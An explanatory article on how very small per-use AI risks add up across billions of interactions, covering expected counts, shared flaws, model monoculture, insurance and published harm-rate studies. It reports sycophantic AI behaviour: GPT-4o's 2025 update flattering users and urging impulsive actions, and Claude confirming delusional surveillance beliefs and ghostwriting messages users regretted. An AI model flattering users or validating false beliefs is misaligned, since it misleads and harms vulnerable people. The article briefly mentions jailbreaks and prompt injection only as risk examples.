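# Very small AI risks that add up over millions of uses

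## How does a tiny risk become a large number of harms?

Accumulated harm is the total harm from many separate uses of a product, each of which carries little risk or does little damage. The idea is familiar from medicines and aircraft, where a rare fault can still kill people every year because so many people take the medicine or fly. It also applies to AI chatbots, because the most popular one answers billions of messages a day.

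Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and each has 10 interactions with it a day, where an interaction is one question and its answer. Suppose also that one interaction in 10 million, a rate made up for this example, leads to a serious injury that would not otherwise have happened. An assessor who looked at one interaction would see nothing worth fixing, but a billion interactions a day would lead to 100 injuries a day, or 36,500 a year. Each user has 3,650 interactions a year, so their yearly risk is about 1 in 2,740.

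### Two formulas

The per-interaction rate, p, is the probability that one use of the system leads to a given harm. The deployment volume, N, is the number of uses in a stated period. Their product, N × p, is the expected count, which is the average number of harms in that period.

The figure of 100 injuries a day is only an average. If the injuries happen independently, the daily number will vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of 100), so nearly all days will have between 80 and 120. If they share a cause, such as a flaw in every copy of the model, there may be none for months and then thousands in a week.

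A different formula gives the chance of at least one harm. If each of N interactions independently causes harm with probability p, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version, called the aggregate risk, in which each query has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour. The aggregate risk is 1 minus the product of every query's chance of not producing that behaviour. When all the probabilities are equal, this reduces to the simpler formula.

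A one-in-10-million event has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in 10 million tries, though people tend to guess that it is almost certain. With p = 1/N, the probability of no event in N tries is (1 − 1/N)^N, which for large N is very close to 1/e, or 37%. The expected number of events is exactly 1, but about 37% of runs of N tries have no event, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. The imaginary chatbot has 10 million interactions every 14.4 minutes, so the chance of at least one injury in any such interval is about 63%.

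When N × p is small, the two formulas give nearly the same number. For example, an expected count of 0.01 corresponds to a 0.995% chance of at least one event. The results diverge when the expected count is around 1. At an expected count of 3, the chance of at least one event is already 95%. Beyond that, this chance is of little use for comparing services, since it is practically 100% for both a service with 10 expected injuries and one with 10,000.

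By the same arithmetic, a developer can test a model honestly and find nothing. Safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues point out, while deployed models handle billions a day. A test of 1,000 interactions with the imaginary chatbot would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing even one injury. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary of the same research, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards) that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after a million attempts in real use.

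### Choosing the unit

Here is the imaginary chatbot again, with nothing changed except the unit.

| Unit | Interactions | Expected count | Chance of at least one injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interaction | 1 | 0.0000001 | 1 in 10 million |
| One user, one day | 10 | 0.000001 | 1 in 1 million |
| One user, one year | 3,650 | 0.000365 | 1 in 2,740 |
| One user, 50 years | 182,500 | 0.018 | 1 in 55 |
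| Whole service, 14.4 minutes | 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| Whole service, one day | 1 billion | 100 | practically certain |
| Whole service, one year | 365 billion | 36,500 | practically certain |

Every row is correct, but the useful one depends on the reader. Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot needs the user-year figure, while a health ministry needs the service-year figure. The choice can also matter in law, because the same product could comply with a rule about the danger to one user but break a rule about the total number of people injured.

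It is easy to make mistakes by mixing rates per message with rates per conversation. If a typical conversation has five messages, a rate of 1 in 10 million per message is 1 in 2 million per conversation, so two companies with identical products could publish figures that differ by a factor of five.

The most useful unit for measuring a risk depends on how the harm happens. A wrong drug dose appears in one message, so a rate per message makes sense. If a chatbot feeds somebody's delusion over several weeks, no single message caused the harm, and the natural unit is the user, or at least the conversation. If an AI agent (a system that carries out a job in many steps, using software tools) deletes the wrong folder, the natural unit is the task.

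The user-year figure of 1 in 2,740 is an average over all users. If every injury fell on a vulnerable 1% of them, each of those people would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 28 and everyone else would have none. The service would still cause 36,500 injuries a year.

### Rare severe harms and frequent slight ones

"Small risk" can mean a small probability of something terrible or a high probability of something trivial. Both add up over many uses, but they require different calculations, and people often confuse them.

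Nearly every conversation with an AI does no damage, but very rarely one could contribute to a death. If there are enough conversations that several deaths are likely each year, the expected number of deaths is a more useful measure than the chance of at least one, which is close to 100% whether the expected number is 10 or 10,000.

When a single event would be a catastrophe, the chance of at least one matters more than the expected number. Jones and colleagues focus mainly on such cases. One of their examples is whether any of a series of attempts gets a model to explain how to make chlorine gas. Suppose the imaginary chatbot helps somebody carry out a mass poisoning once in 10 trillion interactions, a rate a million times lower than the one for injuries. The expected number of mass poisonings is then 0.0365 a year. That means a 3.6% chance of at least one each year, and about a 31% chance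 over ten years if the volume of interactions holds steady.

Some harms are probable but trivial. Suppose one answer in 100 nudges the reader's opinion on some question by a hundredth of a point on a 100-point scale. At a billion answers a day, the chance of at least one nudge is effectively 100% within the first second, so that probability is useless for measuring the harm. The expected count of 10 million nudges a day is more useful, but it means little until it is multiplied by the size of each nudge.

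The direction of the nudges matters too. Each user receives 36 or 37 a year. If they all push the same way and none wears off, the average opinion of 100 million people moves by about 0.37 points in a year. If half push one way and half the other, a typical user drifts by about 0.06 points and the population average hardly moves. So for slight harms of this kind, finding out whether the effects point the same way and whether they last is at least as important as counting them. One model talking to everybody could plausibly push people in the same direction.

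The two kinds of harm can have the same average size. If each interaction with a chatbot carries a 1 in 10 million chance of a death that shortens the victim's life by 40 years, the average loss is about two minutes per interaction. A chatbot that wasted two minutes of everyone's time at each use would take away about the same number of hours, but hardly anyone would treat the two products alike. The evidence would also differ, because a death has a date and perhaps an inquest, whereas the wasted minutes would show up only if somebody compared users with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

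### How large N is for real services

The best public message count is ChatGPT's, and it is more than a year old. Users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to Panto, a software vendor relaying a paper by OpenAI. With 700 million weekly users, that is about 26 messages per user each week. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* gives a matching daily figure of 2.5 billion prompts, compared with roughly 14 billion daily searches on Google. OpenAI has not published a newer daily number, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*.

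The user base has since grown to 1.2 billion weekly users, the figure OpenAI was citing by late September 2026, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. If each of them still sends 26 messages a week, the volume is now about 4.4 billion messages a day. This estimate could be too high, because newcomers may use the service less than early enthusiasts did. It could also be too low, because people may send more messages the longer they use the service. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found in a sample of recent accounts that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, so N can rise even when nobody new joins.

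If each message carried the imaginary 1 in 10 million risk of injury, the 2025 volume would lead to 250 expected injuries a day, and the volume estimated for 2026 would lead to about 440. The average ChatGPT user sends fewer than four messages a day, compared with 10 in the imaginary case, so each user's yearly risk would be lower, at about 1 in 7,500. The total number of injuries would still be several times larger than in the imaginary case.

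The right N also depends on the harm. For a harm that only images can cause, N should count images and exclude text messages. ChatGPT users generate 1.5 billion images each week, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product.

For other services, the public figures are mostly user counts. Google's come from its chief executive in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) and from its October results, reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

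| Service | Users | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week | September 2026 | The News in Data |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion a month | October 2026 | Rijo |
| AI Mode in Google Search | over 1 billion a month | July 2026 | Pichai |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month | May 2025 | The News in Data |
| Claude | 245 million a month (outside estimate) | May 2026 | The News in Data |
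| Grok | 117 million a month | March 2026 | The News in Data |

These counts are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who opened the app just once that month, so ChatGPT's weekly count is stricter. Company figures can also differ from outside estimates. In May 2026 the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users, while Google's own figure was 900 million. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that the 1.2 billion for ChatGPT may include duplicates, since one person can have several accounts and devices. Duplicates do not change the number of messages, but they mean that fewer people share those messages, so each person's risk is somewhat higher than the division suggests.

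None of this makes the estimate useless here. A 25% error in N turns 100 expected injuries into 75 or 125, a small error compared with that in p, which can easily be a factor of ten.

A bigger problem is that user counts are becoming a poor guide to how much the models are used. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the Gemini app's monthly users rose by 54%, while traffic through Google's API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, rose from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to Rijo's figures. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day, but the number of interactions can't be calculated from the total alone. At 1,000 tokens per call, it would be 46 billion calls a day; at 100,000, which is possible when a model works through long documents, it would be 460 million.

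Agents are one reason for the gap. A person types one instruction, and the agent may call the model dozens of times, sometimes handing parts of the job to other models whose output no human reads. Each call is another chance for something to go wrong, but the number of users stays the same. The message statistics in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* exclude enterprise accounts and its programming agent, Codex, so they miss much of this activity.

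OpenAI said in September 2026 that more than 35 million people a week use Codex and its office counterpart, ChatGPT Work, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). Suppose each of them sets one task a day and each task takes 50 model calls. This group, about 3% the size of ChatGPT's weekly user base, would then generate 1.75 billion calls a day. If each call has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing an injury, the risk per task is 1 in 200,000, and we would expect 175 injuries a day.

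## When does multiplying the rate by the volume give the wrong answer?

Multiplying the failure rate p by the number of uses N gives the correct average number of failures whenever p is the true rate for those uses, even if the failures share a cause. The result can mislead when the average is a poor forecast of what will happen, or when p comes from one group of uses and N from another. Even a correct count of failures doesn't measure how much harm they cause.

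### One flaw in every copy

Suppose each release of a model is used a billion times, and each use has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. The expected number of harms per release is 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32, so nearly every release will cause between 900 and 1,100 harms.

Now suppose that harm comes only from a flaw in the model itself, which every copy shares. One release in 100 has the flaw, and one in 10,000 uses of that release causes harm. The average is still 1,000 harms per release, but the flawed release causes about 100,000 and the other 99 cause none. When many failures share one source, engineers call it common-cause failure.

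| Harms per release | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 32 | 9,950 |
| Typical release | about 1,000 | 0 |
| Roughly the worst release in 100 | 1,074 | 100,000 |

A good record is weak evidence of safety here, because someone who watches 50 releases of the second kind has a 61% chance of seeing no harm.

Even a very small correlation between uses can make the count much more variable. If the outcomes of any two uses have correlation ρ, the variance of the count is N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). In the shared-flaw case ρ is only about 0.0001, too small to notice by comparing pairs of conversations. But the formula multiplies ρ by about a billion, which raises the standard deviation about 300-fold.

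If each harm leads to a $10,000 claim, an insurer's average cost is $10 million per release, whether failures are independent or come from the shared flaw. The insurer could set aside $11 million and almost never run out if failures are independent, but it would need $1 billion to cover the shared flaw. Selling more policies makes costs more predictable only when failures are independent. The standard deviation then falls from 3.2% of the average at 1,000 expected harms to 0.32% at 100,000, which is why large insurers can predict their costs. With the shared flaw, it is about ten times the average at any volume.

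Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, checked the failure of a foundation model, a large general model on which other companies build their products, against six classical conditions for insurability. Losses would not be independent, and no customer would pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, spread the risk of hurricanes. For AI they lack an agreed trigger, because an outage at a provider may not track the insured losses. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to cap or exclude such losses well before any government backstop appears. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain, according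 to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*.

Emergency services have the same difficulty. If a release lasts 100 days, independent failures would send about 10 people a day to a helpline, and a helpline with room for 20 would seldom turn anyone away. The shared flaw would send it 1,000 a day. Capacity of two or three times the average easily covers ordinary variation but is almost useless in a hundredfold jump.

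A mild example occurred on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. A single update had changed the behaviour of a very widely used product within days, and withdrawing it could reverse the change. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) counts it as an advantage of shared models that when a provider fixes a defect, every customer that adopts the corrected version benefits.

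### Different models, same mistakes

Using several models should spread the risk, but how much depends on how similar the models are. Researchers study this problem as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan set out the theory in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would.

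*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have 80% of the foundation model market, so a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models. The paper adds that each provider maintains several model families that fail in different ways, which reduces this risk.

A company that buys AI from several vendors may be less protected than it thinks. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes a report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes two reasons for this. One is concentration risk, where apparently separate products depend on the same model or cloud service. The other is correlation risk, where products with no common supplier still make similar mistakes because they learned from similar data or use similar logic. The report is based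 on 50 interviews and does not measure how often either happens.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, though the models it tested are now old. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so as models improve, their failures may become both rarer and more alike.

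Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute the usual reading of such results. Two models that have nothing in common will still agree more than their accuracy predicts if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same data and allowed each question its own difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But they also show that their method can miss correlation. OpenAI's models probably have much of their design and training in common, yet when the method was applied to them alone, it found almost no excess correlation, because it classed whatever they all got wrong as difficult. The correlation reappeared as more varied models were added. The paper concludes that these data can't show which explanation is right.

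For someone counting harms, I'd say the dispute matters less than it seems to.

If every model gets a question wrong, a company that switches vendors will still get a wrong answer, whether the cause is the models' shared training or the question itself.

### When a few people carry most of the risk

Correlated decisions can also concentrate the harm on fewer people without changing the total. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. Every firm turns away 75%, so the number of rejections is fixed. If the firms judged independently, 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

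Real hiring data contain the same pattern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which follows the same applicants across several employers that used the vendor pymetrics, found that 4% of those who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly and eventually learned that all the firms used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. Peng and Garg argue, however, that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who get several offers can choose among them and about as many people find work overall. Applicants can benefit on average even if those at the bottom are rejected everywhere.

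When people have repeated conversations with a chatbot, the expected number of harmful conversations doesn't determine how many people are harmed. Suppose a million people each have 1,000 conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 does harm. The expected count is a million harmful conversations. If the conversations are independent, about 632,000 people will have at least one. At the other extreme, one person in 1,000 is harmed in every conversation and nobody else ever is. The count is still a million, but only 1,000 people are harmed. Real users are somewhere in between. Someone in a mental-health crisis may return to the same subject every night, and a chatbot with a memory carries part of one conversation into the next.

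Multiplying the rate by the volume can give a badly wrong total if vulnerable people are also heavy users. Suppose 1% of 100 million users are vulnerable, and each sends 100 messages a day with a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm per message. Everyone else sends 10 a day, with a 1 in 10 million chance of harm per message. The vulnerable users suffer 1,000 harms a day, and the rest suffer 99. A researcher who samples one message from each user will estimate a rate of about 1 in 5 million. Multiplying that rate by the 1.09 billion daily messages gives 217 harms, a fifth of the true 1,099. Sampling messages at random, so that heavy users count in proportion to their use, removes the error.

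A rate measured in one group of users may also not apply to another. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm and treats it as a property of a model in its setting, because the same behaviour can hurt one group more severely than another. A rate measured among office workers would be weak evidence about a homework helper for children.

### Harm that does not grow in proportion

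When we multiply the rate by the volume, we assume that the thousandth failure does as much damage as the first. That is often false for slight effects, because they fade. If the imaginary chatbot's nudges all pushed the same way and never wore off, the yearly shift of 0.37 points would reach 3.7 points after ten years. If a nudge lasted 30 days on average, the shift would level off at about 0.03 points.

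Other harms appear only past a threshold. If a chatbot switches one vote in 1,000 in an election with 100 million voters, always towards the same candidate, it switches 100,000 votes and changes the margin by 200,000. An opponent who was ahead by 5 million would still win, but one who was ahead by 150,000 would lose. If half the switched votes went each way, the chatbot would influence the same number of people but the margin would hardly change.

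Multiplying the rate by the volume also gives the wrong answer when the damage from each error depends on how many others arrive with it. Suppose volunteers who maintain a piece of software can check 20 bug reports a day and receive 10 genuine ones. Five false reports a day from AI agents would waste some of their time, but 50 would leave about two-thirds of the genuine reports unchecked.

In finance, the worry is herding. Kerbl (2025) warns that institutions relying on the same AI systems for investment decisions could end up with the same exposures. A single fund selling a bond on a model's advice barely affects the price, but if hundreds sell it in the same hour, there may be no buyers.

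Herding could happen even when people use different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so they tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, and the correlations don't show that people who consult the models adopt their errors. Still, such high correlations make it unsafe to assume that different chatbots' mistakes cancel out.

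### Attackers choose the query

An average rate describes ordinary users, who stumble on a model's weak points by accident. An attacker looks for them.

Suppose a service handles a billion uses in ten days and gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses, so it is expected to give 1,000. One odd phrasing gets a dangerous answer half the time, but ordinary users type it only once in a billion uses, so it adds just 0.5 to the expected total. Then somebody posts it online. If 10,000 people try it each day for ten days before the developer blocks it, they will get about 50,000 dangerous answers from 0.01% of the traffic. Blocking it after one day would cut that to about 5,000. Developers could not have predicted this from the average rate before the post, which is why they also try to forecast the most dangerous queries.

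A successful attack also attracts imitators, so the rate and the volume rise together. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on pricing AI services, describes such a case, in which a prompt injection exploit (hidden instructions that hijack a model) spreads through the chains of software tools that agents use. Past losses are too few to estimate how often this will happen, so the paper suggests borrowing figures from cloud outages and attacks on software suppliers. Similar models make the spread easier, because agents built on a few of them are likely to share security vulnerabilities as well as biases (*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025).

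### Gross and net harm

Gross harm is the number of harms among a system's users. Net harm is that number minus the harms the same people would have suffered without the system. Any product with a billion users will have an alarming gross total. If a misfortune strikes one person in 10,000 each year, it will strike about 120,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users annually, even if the chatbot has no effect on it.

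Suppose 10 million people have worrying symptoms. Without a chatbot, 10,000 of them put off seeing a doctor and come to serious harm. With a chatbot, the number falls to 7,000. Of those, 5,000 would have delayed anyway, and 2,000 would have gone to a doctor if the chatbot had not wrongly reassured them. The chatbot also persuades 5,000 people who would otherwise have been harmed to go in time. The gross harm is 7,000 cases and the net harm is minus 3,000, so the chatbot prevents more serious harm than it causes.

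Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, call the 2,000 poor decisions attributable to the use of AI "counterfactual misses" and the 5,000 good ones "counterfactual hits". They argue that misses may harm the people who decided to deploy the system far more than hits benefit them, and that hindsight bias makes misses seem more frequent than they are. A wrongly reassured patient may find the conversation and sue, while somebody who saw a doctor in time may never know what would have happened otherwise.

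A philosopher using the counterfactual account of harm would also pick out the 2,000. On that account, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out, a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. But population data can't reveal this number. Even a perfect trial that gave the chatbot to half the patients at random would measure only the net difference of 3,000, which could come from no misses and 3,000 hits, or from 7,000 misses and 10,000 hits.

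The best argument for defenders of AI is based on scale. If the average use does more good than harm, the net benefit is N × (b − h), where N is the number of uses, b is the benefit per use and h is the harm per use. A larger N increases the net benefit and can never make it negative. Withdrawing the chatbot would spare its 2,000 victims but allow 5,000 other injuries. The argument is sound as long as b and h stay constant as use grows and both are measured against what people would have done otherwise. A shared flaw or a threshold can make b or h change with use. The second condition is easy to forget when measuring benefits, because a user who would have found the same answer with a search engine has gained only a little time.

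The subtraction also needs a sensible baseline. For misuse risks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends models that separate the harm expected without AI from the additional harm that AI enables. Using the previous AI model as the baseline hides how much risk has accumulated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope in which developers accept progressively more dangerous models because each is only slightly worse than what is already available. If every release raises the risk by 5% over the one before, each increase looks small, but after 20 releases the risk is 2.65 times the original.

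Even a correct net figure may not show who is harmed. The patients who gained and those who lost all used the chatbot. But suppose a model saves 100 million office workers ten minutes a week and helps criminals defraud 10,000 pensioners who have never used it. Lehner and Yeo find many settings in which AI has positive expected utility for its intended beneficiaries but strongly negative utility for other stakeholders. Established risk management does allow some such trade-offs. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which accepts a risk if equal or greater reductions elsewhere make up for it. They doubt that such methods transfer easily to AI, whose harms range from financial loss to violations of rights and may have no common scale. Subtracting the pensioners' losses from the workers'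 minutes means putting a value on each and deciding whether benefits to some people can justify harm to others.

A net benefit also does not excuse harm that the developer could easily prevent. If a small change to the medical chatbot would stop 1,500 of the 2,000 wrong reassurances without removing any of the good advice, the existing chatbot should be compared with the improved version. By that comparison, it causes 1,500 extra injuries.

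## What harm rates have been measured in deployed AI systems?

Hardly anyone has measured how often AI systems harm people. Most published rates are for something easier to observe, such as messages that suggest distress or wrong answers. Two studies of hospital records come closer to measuring harm, because they start from patients whose clinical notes connect a chatbot to their illness. But they can't show how ill those patients would have been without the chatbot.

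### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

The most quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users or messages that showed signs of mental health trouble.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
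| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The last column is based on the number of weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, as the Australian Psychological Society's figures were for the first two rows. One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. If the percentages still held for today's 1.2 billion weekly users, the first row would represent 840,000 people and each of the others 1.8 million. OpenAI does not seem to have published newer percentages, and it warned that these could change materially as its methods improved.

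The multiplication is correct, but the percentages are rounded. This matters little for 0.07% but a lot for 0.01%, which could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015% before rounding. At the July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, that range is 0.9 million to 2.7 million messages. The weekly number of people also can't be converted into a yearly one without knowing how many of them are the same from week to week. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and 29 million if they were different people each week.

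All these figures count signs of distress, not harm. They don't distinguish someone who was suicidal long before opening the app from someone the app made suicidal.

OpenAI's weekly figures are hard to compare with rates in the general population. In US government surveys, about 1.5% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. If each spell of planning lasted a week, about 0.03% of adults would be planning suicide in any given week, a fifth of OpenAI's 0.15%. If each spell lasted five weeks, the share would be 0.14%, almost the same as OpenAI's. OpenAI can also count only the people who bring the subject up with a chatbot, and its users are not a random sample of American adults. About 1 person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, nearly five times OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis, but many of them will show no sign of it in a given week's messages.

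Deaths have a clearer baseline rate, meaning how often they would happen among the same people without the AI system. Roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide, and at that rate there would be about 108,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT's weekly users. If the chatbot raised or lowered their risk by 5%, it would cause or prevent about 5,400 deaths a year, and OpenAI's percentages could be the same either way.

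OpenAI also measured how ChatGPT replied, which is closer to a failure rate. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. But it did not publish the original share, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

OpenAI's test results do not show how often its model gives bad replies in ordinary use. The updated model met the standards in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, but OpenAI picked those conversations for their difficulty and says that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Applying the 9% failure rate to the 0.05% of messages with suicidal signs would give about 810,000 bad replies a week at the 2025 volume, which is almost certainly wrong. The standard is also uncertain, because clinicians who rated the same replies agreed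 on which were undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Why rare cases are hard to count

Suppose 1 message in 10,000 comes from someone with signs of psychosis, and an automatic detector flags every such message but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In 10 million messages, it would flag 1,000 correctly and 9,999 wrongly. Only about 9% of the 10,999 flagged messages would be true cases, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of all messages correctly.

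The general formula is precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are genuine, π is the true prevalence, r is the share of true cases that the detector catches (its recall), and f is the share of other messages that it wrongly flags. With π at 1 in 10,000 and perfect recall, the result depends almost entirely on f:

| False-positive rate (f) | Flagged per 10 million messages | Genuine share of flagged messages |
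|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,990 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10,999 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1,100 | 91% |

Counting every flagged message in the second row as harmful would give a prevalence of 0.11%, 11 times the true rate. Researchers who know r and f can correct for this with the formula π = (F − f) / (r − f), where F is the share of messages flagged. But the result is sensitive to small errors in f, the false-positive rate. Suppose F is 0.11%, r is 100% and f is 0.1%, which gives a prevalence of 0.01%. Overestimating f by 5% would halve that estimate, and overestimating it by 10% would reduce the estimate to zero.

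False alarms also accumulate when flags are counted by user instead of by message. At 26 messages a week, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message would wrongly flag about 2.6% of healthy users every week, 37 times the 0.07% of users that OpenAI reported. So OpenAI's method must be considerably better than this. If the 0.01% of messages it reported is the share its system flagged, its false-positive rate can't be much above 0.01%. But even a rate of 0.005% would mean that half the flagged messages were false alarms. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it gives no figures for precision or recall.

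Human reviewers can estimate a detector's precision with little work by reading 1,000 flagged messages and counting the genuine cases. Finding the cases it missed takes much more work. If the detector catches only half the true cases, the rest are scattered among the unflagged messages at a rate of about 1 in 20,000, and reviewers would have to read about 200,000 messages to find ten.

### Conversations that could mislead Claude's users

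Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied disempowerment in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes.

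They took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" on all three forms. The rates below, from Anthropic's summary of the research, are shares of the whole sample.

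| Form | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms delusional beliefs or presents invented information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

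In some of the severe cases, Claude told users they were right to believe in organised surveillance by relatives or intelligence services, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote dozens of romantic messages for people who sent them mostly unchanged.

With about 1,140 cases of severe reality distortion, the sampling error is only about 6% either way, but misclassification could be a much larger source of error. Screening reduces this problem because the larger model rated only 110,233 conversations instead of 1.5 million. Even so, if it had wrongly rated 1% of the screened conversations as severe, false alarms would account for nearly all of the 1,140 cases. Sharma and colleagues checked the model against human ratings of 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. Its ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Fifty conversations are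 far too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1%. The descriptions of the severe cases make it implausible that most were false alarms, but the true rate could easily be half or double the published one. The researchers also warn against reading the rates as precise estimates.

In a separate check, the screening discarded 12% of the conversations that the full method would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

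Sharma and colleagues multiply their rate by an assumed 100 million conversations a day and get 76,000 conversations with severe potential for reality distortion. This assumes that every chatbot behaves like Claude and is used for the same mix of subjects. About 40% of the conversations in the sample involved software development, and well under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any form, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mostly for personal advice could have a rate several times higher. The researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so the number of people involved is unknown.

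The measure closest to a count of harm is what the paper calls actualized disempowerment, meaning signs in the text that the user was misled or acted against their values. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief, sometimes followed by action such as ending a relationship, appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample. Signs that a user had acted against their values appeared in 0.018%, or about 270. These users had typically sent a message that Claude had written or coached, then expressed regret with remarks such as "it wasn't me". At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean 48,000 and 18,000 cases a day.

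Sharma and colleagues think these two rates are probably too low, since few people come back to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. That is plausible, but false alarms could also inflate the rates, and the researchers tested these particular classifiers on only a handful of real examples. The method also doesn't show what the same people would have done without Claude. For example, someone who sends an angry message to an ex-partner might have written a worse one alone.

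The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal conversations can't fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matched the release of new Claude models, but the rise was gradual. People may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as the models improved, users may have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, which would leave troubling conversations as a larger share of those rated.

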